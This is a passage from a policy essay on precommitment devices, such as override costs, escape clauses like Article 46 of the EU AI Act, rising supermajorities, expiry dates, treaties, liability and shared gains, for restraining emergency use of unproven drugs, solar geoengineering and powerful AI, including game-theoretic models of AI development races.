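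Elster came to doubt that societies bind themselves as individuals do. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, which opens a second book on the subject, Elster (2000) credits this change of mind to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to restrict themselves, only others. Elster thinks the remark goes too far but is closer to the truth than the earlier view.

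Elster's *Ulises revisitado* gives an example from the French Revolution. In 1789 Louis XVI gathered troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting. The constitution of 1791 then barred the king from stationing troops within about 59 km of the legislature without its permission. The assembly was binding the king, who had no say over the constitution.

A majority can also bind its successors. If 51 per cent of delegates favour strong property rights but expect to lose support, they can put those rights in the constitution and require a two-thirds vote to change them. Elster accepts that some assemblies do bind themselves, as Hungary's did in 1989–90 when it created a court that could strike down parliament's laws. But a society has almost nothing outside itself to enforce its commitments, except international bodies with powers of enforcement, such as the International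 Monetary Fund. By contrast, someone who fears wasting an inheritance can put it in an account that stays locked for a year.

An evaluation standard can be useful because it binds other people. The American vaccine standard of 2020, for example, restrained companies and made it harder for the White House to intervene. But people who never agreed to a rule have less reason to follow it, and a government that supports a ban on SRM may mainly want to restrain another government.

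Constitutions also limit when they can be amended, and AI companies and regulators could copy this. In Norway, members of parliament must propose a constitutional amendment in one parliamentary term and adopt it in another, and many constitutions forbid amendments during a state of emergency. An AI company could promise that any weakening of its safety policy would take effect only after a year. It could still cancel the promise, but it would have to do so openly.

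### Why a sensible plan may not last

Even a calm and well-informed government may abandon a good plan. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why with the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once people have built there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees, and people build because they expect this protection.

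Suppose, with invented numbers, that the houses are worth 10 to their owners, a flood would cause 50 in damage, and levees cost 30. Once the houses exist, the levees are worth building because they prevent a larger loss. The owners gain 10 and taxpayers pay 30, so society is 20 worse off than if nobody had built the houses. If people believed that the government would never build levees, they would not risk losing 50 to gain 10.

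The government in this example looks ahead and makes the best choice at each point, but it ignores how people's expectations of the levees affect where they build. Kydland and Prescott make the same point about patents. Once someone has invented a drug, letting everyone make it would help more people, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to develop drugs.

A firm standard can do good before any crisis begins by giving companies and governments more reason to act early. A drug company that expects regulators to accept weak evidence in a crisis has less reason to pay for a good trial beforehand, and a government that expects to be able to use SRM has less reason to cut emissions. This argument is weaker when refusing an intervention would harm people who could not have prepared, like the Ebola patients of 2014.

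A rule can set different responses in advance for different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* contrasts a rule that forbids all flood relief with one that varies by circumstance, such as a government's promise to protect only houses built before a certain date.

### A standard that can be overridden at a cost

Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a compromise between a rigid rule and free choice. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but it can still dismiss the banker if it accepts a loss. That loss deters the government from interfering in ordinary times. In an extreme shock, the banker gives way to the government, knowing that it would accept the loss.

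*Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002) cites similar arrangements in New Zealand and Britain. The British Treasury may instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". People are unlikely to agree on what counts as extreme, so an opportunistic government can use the power too soon. For the arrangement to work, everyone must also believe that the government would intervene in a real crisis and hold back otherwise.

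The following illustration, with invented numbers, applies the idea to an unproven intervention. Let *b* be the true net benefit of using it now, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. The decision-maker overestimates this benefit by *d*, and overriding the standard costs them *c*. They override it when

*b* + *d* > *c*.

If *c* equals *d*, the cost cancels the mistake, and they override the standard exactly when *b* is above zero. Suppose *d* is 30:

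| True net benefit *b* | Benefit as it seems in the crisis | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 | *c* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −10 | Refuse (right) | Refuse (right) | Refuse (right) |
| −10 | 20 | Use (wrong) | Refuse (right) | Refuse (right) |
| 15 | 45 | Use (right) | Use (right) | Refuse (wrong) |
| 50 | 80 | Use (right) | Use (right) | Use (right) |

The decision-maker uses some harmful measures when the cost is too low and refuses some useful ones when it is too high. They judge very good and very bad measures correctly at all three costs, so the size of the cost matters most in close cases.

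No single cost of overriding is right if officials overestimate the benefit of measures by different amounts in different crises. Suppose the overestimate, *d*, is 10 in half of all crises and 50 in the rest, while the cost of overriding, *c*, stays at 30. When *d* is 10, officials refuse measures with a true benefit between 0 and 20. When *d* is 50, they use measures that do up to 20 of net harm. If the true benefit, *b*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between −100 and 100, they choose wrongly in 10 per cent of crises. If officials instead underestimate the benefit, perhaps because they fear blame, any cost of overriding makes their decisions worse.

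The effect of an override burden also depends on whether it is a real loss to society. With *d* at 30 and the same range of benefits, the average result is 22.75 per crisis if overriding carries no burden, and 25 if it carries a burden of 30 that only the decision-maker bears. If the 30 is pure waste, such as a pointless delay, the average falls to 10. A good override burden therefore falls on the decision-maker without destroying anything useful. Requiring them to publish reasons, put their name to the decision or compensate people who are harmed can work this way.

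Nobody can measure *d* in advance, and *c* may change during the crisis. If frightened voters demand action, a politician may gain from overriding the standard. The devices below are meant to keep *c* high enough to deter an override, or to give the decision to someone who would face less pressure.

### Exceptions with stated conditions

An escape clause can set out who may relax a standard, for what reasons and for how long. Article 46 of the European Union's AI Act does this for the rule that high-risk AI systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses them. High-risk systems include some that police forces use or that help run critical infrastructure.

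Under Article 46, a national authority can let someone use a system for a limited period while its assessment continues, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life and health. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the exception relaxes the procedure more than the standard. An emergency use authorisation, by contrast, lowers the amount of evidence needed.

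The authority must also tell the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the permission was justified. In very urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system and request permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using it immediately and discard the results.

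That later review is worth having, but it can't undo every harm. If police raid the wrong house because of an AI system's list of suspects, deleting the list won't undo the fear or injury the raid caused.

The exception also came into force before most of the rules it relaxes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable in July. The amended *Article 113* keeps the general application date of 2 August 2026, which applies to Article 46, but delays the sections that define high-risk systems and set the main requirements for them. Those sections apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with uses on the Act's high-risk list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products.

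According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards and the organisations that would carry out assessments were not ready. Until they are, an authority has little to compare an emergency request with, so even a well-written escape clause is of limited use.

The EU has also written exceptions for other products, such as protective equipment and machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748* (2024), which has applied since 29 May 2026, sets emergency procedures for assessing these goods. The procedures are for an "internal market emergency", so a manufacturer can't start them by declaring its own product urgently needed.

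### Separate powers and rising majorities

A leader who can both declare an emergency and use the powers that come with it has a reason to declare one. Giving these roles to different bodies makes abuse harder. Corbett proposes that a group of willing states authorise mid-sized outdoor SRM experiments, perhaps only with a supermajority. A separate body would do the research, and another would monitor it. To join, states would have to agree to respect the limits and accept a forum for disputes.

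A separate monitor may still be weak. Corbett notes that legislatures in practice leave the monitoring of emergency powers almost entirely to courts, which tend to defer to the executive on national security. A state that wants to run a forbidden experiment can also stay out of the group.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed another restraint in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article about terrorist attacks. A simple majority of the legislature could approve an emergency for the first couple of months. Two-month extensions would then need 60 per cent of the vote, then 70, then 80 for every later renewal. In a chamber of 100 members, 50 opponents could block the emergency at first, but 21 could end it after about six months, so a government would have to keep persuading members outside its own party that the danger was real.

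Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by a majority the first time and by 60 per cent after that. During the Covid-19 pandemic, however, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister renew it month by month. It lasted about two years. A rising majority requirement restrains leaders only if they have no easier legal route to similar powers.

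Ackerman's proposal would be dangerous if applied unchanged to a large SRM programme, because a minority of just over a fifth could end its authorisation and so cause termination shock, a sudden jump in temperature. A safer rule would require a larger majority for each increase in cooling and make a failed vote start a slow phase-out. A small group could then still stop the programme from growing without causing termination shock.

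### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends an emergency measure unless its supporters gather enough support to keep it, so opponents no longer have to gather enough support to end it. Corbett suggests limits of about two years for mid-sized SRM experiments, followed by an assessment and a new decision.

Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 ended after two years, as Parliament had planned. Expiry dates have worked less well in the United States, where a national emergency lapses after a year under the National Emergencies Act unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Because the president both declares and renews the emergency, the deadline has led to little more than an annual notice.

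Regulators could state in the original authorisation what new evidence a renewal would require. For an unproven drug, they might require the manufacturer to have enrolled enough patients in a randomised trial. If the manufacturer had not done so, the authorisation would end even if the emergency continued. Some patients might then lose access to a drug that worked, so regulators would need to allow treatment to continue within the trial.

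An expiry date achieves little if nobody can withdraw the measure. For example, permission to use an AI model could expire while people kept running copies they had already downloaded.

### Trials approved before an outbreak

Researchers can write a trial protocol and have ethics committees and regulators approve it before an outbreak. When one comes, they mainly need to add the disease and the drugs. This shortens the period in which doctors can say that no trial is available. It also sets the measure of success before anyone has a stake in the result.

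Researchers set up REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, several years before Covid-19 and planned for it to continue through a pandemic. The trial began enrolling Covid-19 patients in March 2020 and later helped show that the drug tocilizumab saved lives among the critically ill.

A trial prepared in advance is useful only if its planners guessed roughly the right emergency. A pneumonia trial in intensive care units would have been little use for mpox, which most patients recover from at home. Hospitals in poor countries may also lack the staff to keep a trial ready for years. An approved protocol does not stop doctors from prescribing the drug outside the trial. To prevent that, the regulator would have to restrict the drug to trial participants wherever the trial has places.

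SRM researchers could use the same approach for outdoor tests. Before any results arrive, independent parties could set the pass marks that Reflective's roadmap leaves open. Supporters could not then lower a mark after a disappointing test.

### Outside approval

Someone with no stake in an intervention is less likely to overestimate its benefits. Outside approval therefore reduces *d* in the earlier illustration, whereas the other devices mostly raise *c*. The approver must be able to refuse. ARIA's committee and the reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports can't stop the organisations they advise, although they can embarrass them.

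Giving someone a veto can move the problem to whoever has power over them. Economists have proposed contracts under which a government would punish a central bank for causing too much inflation, but Mihov and Sibert report the objection that the government would be tempted not to enforce them. Similarly, a politician who appoints a drug regulator can threaten to dismiss the regulator for following the rules.

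Mihov and Sibert propose an independent committee whose members serve overlapping terms. In their model, some members always vote for zero inflation, while flexible members would accept inflation to raise output, and the public can't tell which are which. After a small shock, a new flexible member often votes for zero inflation to gain a reputation for toughness. After a very large shock, that member values responding more than the reputation. For a wide range of assumptions, the committee does better than either a fixed zero-inflation rule or a single flexible banker with full discretion.

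A committee on unproven interventions might act similarly, refusing weak requests in small crises so that people would trust its approvals in a large one. But the model's members always vote for what they prefer in their final term, because they no longer need a reputation. If terms overlap, only some members are in their final term at any time.

An approver may also be too cautious. People can identify the victims of a drug that a regulator wrongly approved, but they can rarely identify those who would have lived if the regulator had approved another drug sooner. If the regulator published an estimate of the harm from waiting each time it refused a drug, that loss would be easier to see.

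### Treaties

A treaty can bind several governments at once, which avoids Elster's objection that a society has little outside itself to hold it to its commitments. It also gives each government something in return for accepting limits. But it is hard to get enough countries to join and stay.

In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol, one of the treaties on dumping waste at sea, adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering. It would turn their earlier, non-binding rule on ocean fertilisation into law. Governments could permit fertilisation only if an assessment showed that it was legitimate scientific research, and the parties could later extend the rule to other marine techniques. More than a decade later the amendment had not entered into force, because it needs acceptance by two-thirds of the fifty or so parties and only a handful had accepted it. It would bind only the parties that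 accepted it, and it does not cover the stratosphere.

A treaty can also let states withdraw in an emergency. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If a treaty on SRM let each state judge its own emergency, it would do least to restrain a government convinced that it needed to act.

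*Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (Lehmann, 2023) models whether countries would keep an agreement once the technology was available. One group of countries wants to cool the planet by 2 units, another wants to warm it by 1, and both dislike the risks of geoengineering. If each group acts alone and the perceived risk is moderate, the first cools by 5/3 units and the second counters with 4/3 units of warming, so 3 units of effort cool the planet by only 1/3 of a unit. By cooperating, they could get the same result with a ninth of the effort.

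In the model, the threat of returning to this wasteful contest keeps countries in the agreement. If they think geoengineering is riskier, they do less of it in the contest, which weakens the threat and makes the agreement less stable. This is a reason not to rely on fear alone to hold a treaty together. But the model has only two countries, and each can see everything the other does. Lehmann says the incentives would change radically if a country could cheat undetected.

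### When rivals are racing

The devices so far mostly restrain one decision-maker, but an AI developer may think that restraint will only let a rival win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a real-options model, a way of analysing when to make an investment that can't be undone. In the model, two players race to deploy a very powerful AI system. The winner takes most of the benefit, but both suffer if the system causes a catastrophe.

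Let *V* be the value of a safe system, *p* the chance that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it, *R* each player's loss from a catastrophe and *S* the loser's share of the benefit. The expected results are

leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*R* − *I*

follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*R*.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so a player choosing between leading and following can ignore it, however large it is. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2*S*)*pV* is greater than *I*.

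Suppose, with invented numbers, that *V* is 40, *p* is 0.8, *I* is 8 and *S* is zero:

| Loss from a catastrophe, *R* | Leader expects | Follower expects | Advantage of leading | If nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −16 | −40 | 24 | 0 |
| 400 | −56 | −80 | 24 | 0 |

Both players expect to lose, but each would rather lead than follow. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". Doubling the size of the catastrophe makes both players worse off but doesn't change the advantage of leading. With *R* at 200, a player deploys once *V* passes 10, but expects to gain only if *V* is above 60. Counting both players' losses, deployment is worthwhile only if *V* is above 110.

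The pressure is stronger if each player thinks its own system is safer, though at least one must be wrong. If both put their own chance of safety at 0.8 and the rival's at 0.7, with *R* at 200, the advantage of leading rises from 24 to 44, because each also believes it is protecting the world from a worse system. The greater the catastrophe they fear, the more this belief pushes them to deploy.

The last column of the table shows that each player gets zero if neither deploys, which is better than leading at −16. Tan's argument therefore depends on treating the race as already under way and assuming that a player who waits will see the rival deploy. A 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, covers the choice before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the expected loss from an unsafe system is greater than the advantage of going first.

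The two models also differ on how a serious but survivable AI accident would affect the race. Tan predicts that the warning from such an accident would not slow the race by itself. But if *V* is 100 and an accident convinces both players that *R* is 400 rather than 200, the leader's expected result falls from 32 to −8. Waiting is then better than deploying if each player trusts the other to wait. The warning can therefore help if the players can verify each other's restraint, but may achieve little otherwise.

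A company or country that binds only itself can therefore end up worse off. In the example with *V* at 40 and *R* at 200, an override cost above 24 would stop a player from going first. If the rival then deployed, the restrained player would expect to lose 40 instead of 16. Anthropic made its remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors for this reason. An expiry date, outside approver or supermajority requirement in one country has the same weakness unless rival countries accept something similar.

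Verification would help, since a leader who can see that a rival is years away has time to be careful. But Tan warns that if monitoring shows a rival about to succeed, the player who is behind may rush out an unsafe system. Any agreement therefore has to reduce what a player would lose by losing the race, as well as reveal who is ahead.

### Promises that depend on other promises

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race between two AI teams that can each promise beforehand to work safely. The promise takes effect only if both teams make it. A team that then breaks it incurs a penalty that slows its work, but a team that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment.

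The model compares these promises with punishing every team that takes risks. When working unsafely makes a team 1.5 times as fast, working safely is best for everyone if the chance of disaster is above about 33 per cent, but teams still tend to choose speed until that chance reaches about 78 per cent. Between those figures, the promises produce more safe behaviour than punishment alone. Below 33 per cent, taking risks is better overall in the model, and the promises avoid punishing teams for doing so.

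That last advantage doesn't apply to the most dangerous AI systems. In the model, the risk-taking team loses its own winnings in a disaster, whereas in Tan's, a disaster ruins everyone. A 30 per cent chance of losing one's own profits may be acceptable, but not the same chance of global catastrophe. Teams taking risks of that kind should not be able to avoid the rules by declining to promise.

Promises that depend on each other may also never take effect. The London Protocol amendment protects governments from being bound alone, but it can fail to enter into force indefinitely while they wait for one another to accept it.

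### Liability and shared gains

Liability can make a developer account for the loss from a catastrophe, which cancels out in the racing model. Suppose only the developer that causes a catastrophe has to pay a penalty. Tan calculates that if the penalty is twice each player's loss, the developer will deploy only when the two players together expect to gain.

No developer could pay a penalty of twice the cost of global ruin, and nobody could collect it after an extinction. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money with an independent custodian and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate, even if no harm follows. With *R* at 200 and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, the theoretical penalty is 400. A certain forfeit of 80, which is 20 per cent of 400, would deter the developer equally. Smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe deployments. The scheme cannot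 work without an evaluation standard and an outside judge to issue the certificate.

After the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill, governments agreed a convention in 1969 that made tanker owners liable for pollution even without fault and required large tankers to carry insurance against that liability. This gave insurers a financial reason to care about safety. But the convention also capped what owners had to pay, and the largest spills can cost more than the cap.

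Liability would be harder to apply to SRM. Coastal residents can see oil on a beach, but a farmer might never be able to prove that stratospheric aerosol injection caused a particular drought. Governments could agree beforehand to pay whenever rainfall fell below a set level, without requiring proof of the cause. They would sometimes pay for natural droughts, but the country that started the programme would bear more of its possible cost.

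Sharing the gains gives companies less reason to rush, because each receives part of the benefit even if it loses the race. In the example with *R* at 200, the loser would need about 45 per cent of the benefit for the players to deploy only when they expect a combined gain. Tan suggests a *windfall clause*, an agreement to distribute the profits from advanced AI.

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011 is a modest example of sharing agreed in advance. Countries share flu virus samples, and vaccine makers that receive them sign contracts to provide benefits in return. One option is to donate at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine production. No flu pandemic has tested these contracts, and during one a government might block vaccine exports until its own people had enough.

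The winner of an AI race would face the temptation that Kydland and Prescott describe. Promising before the race to share the gains makes everyone safer, but the winner would do better to keep them once the race is over. If its system gave it the dominance that Tan assumes, nobody could force it to share. Rivals would therefore need to receive something before the outcome was known, such as shares in each other's companies, and these would protect them only while courts could still enforce their ownership.
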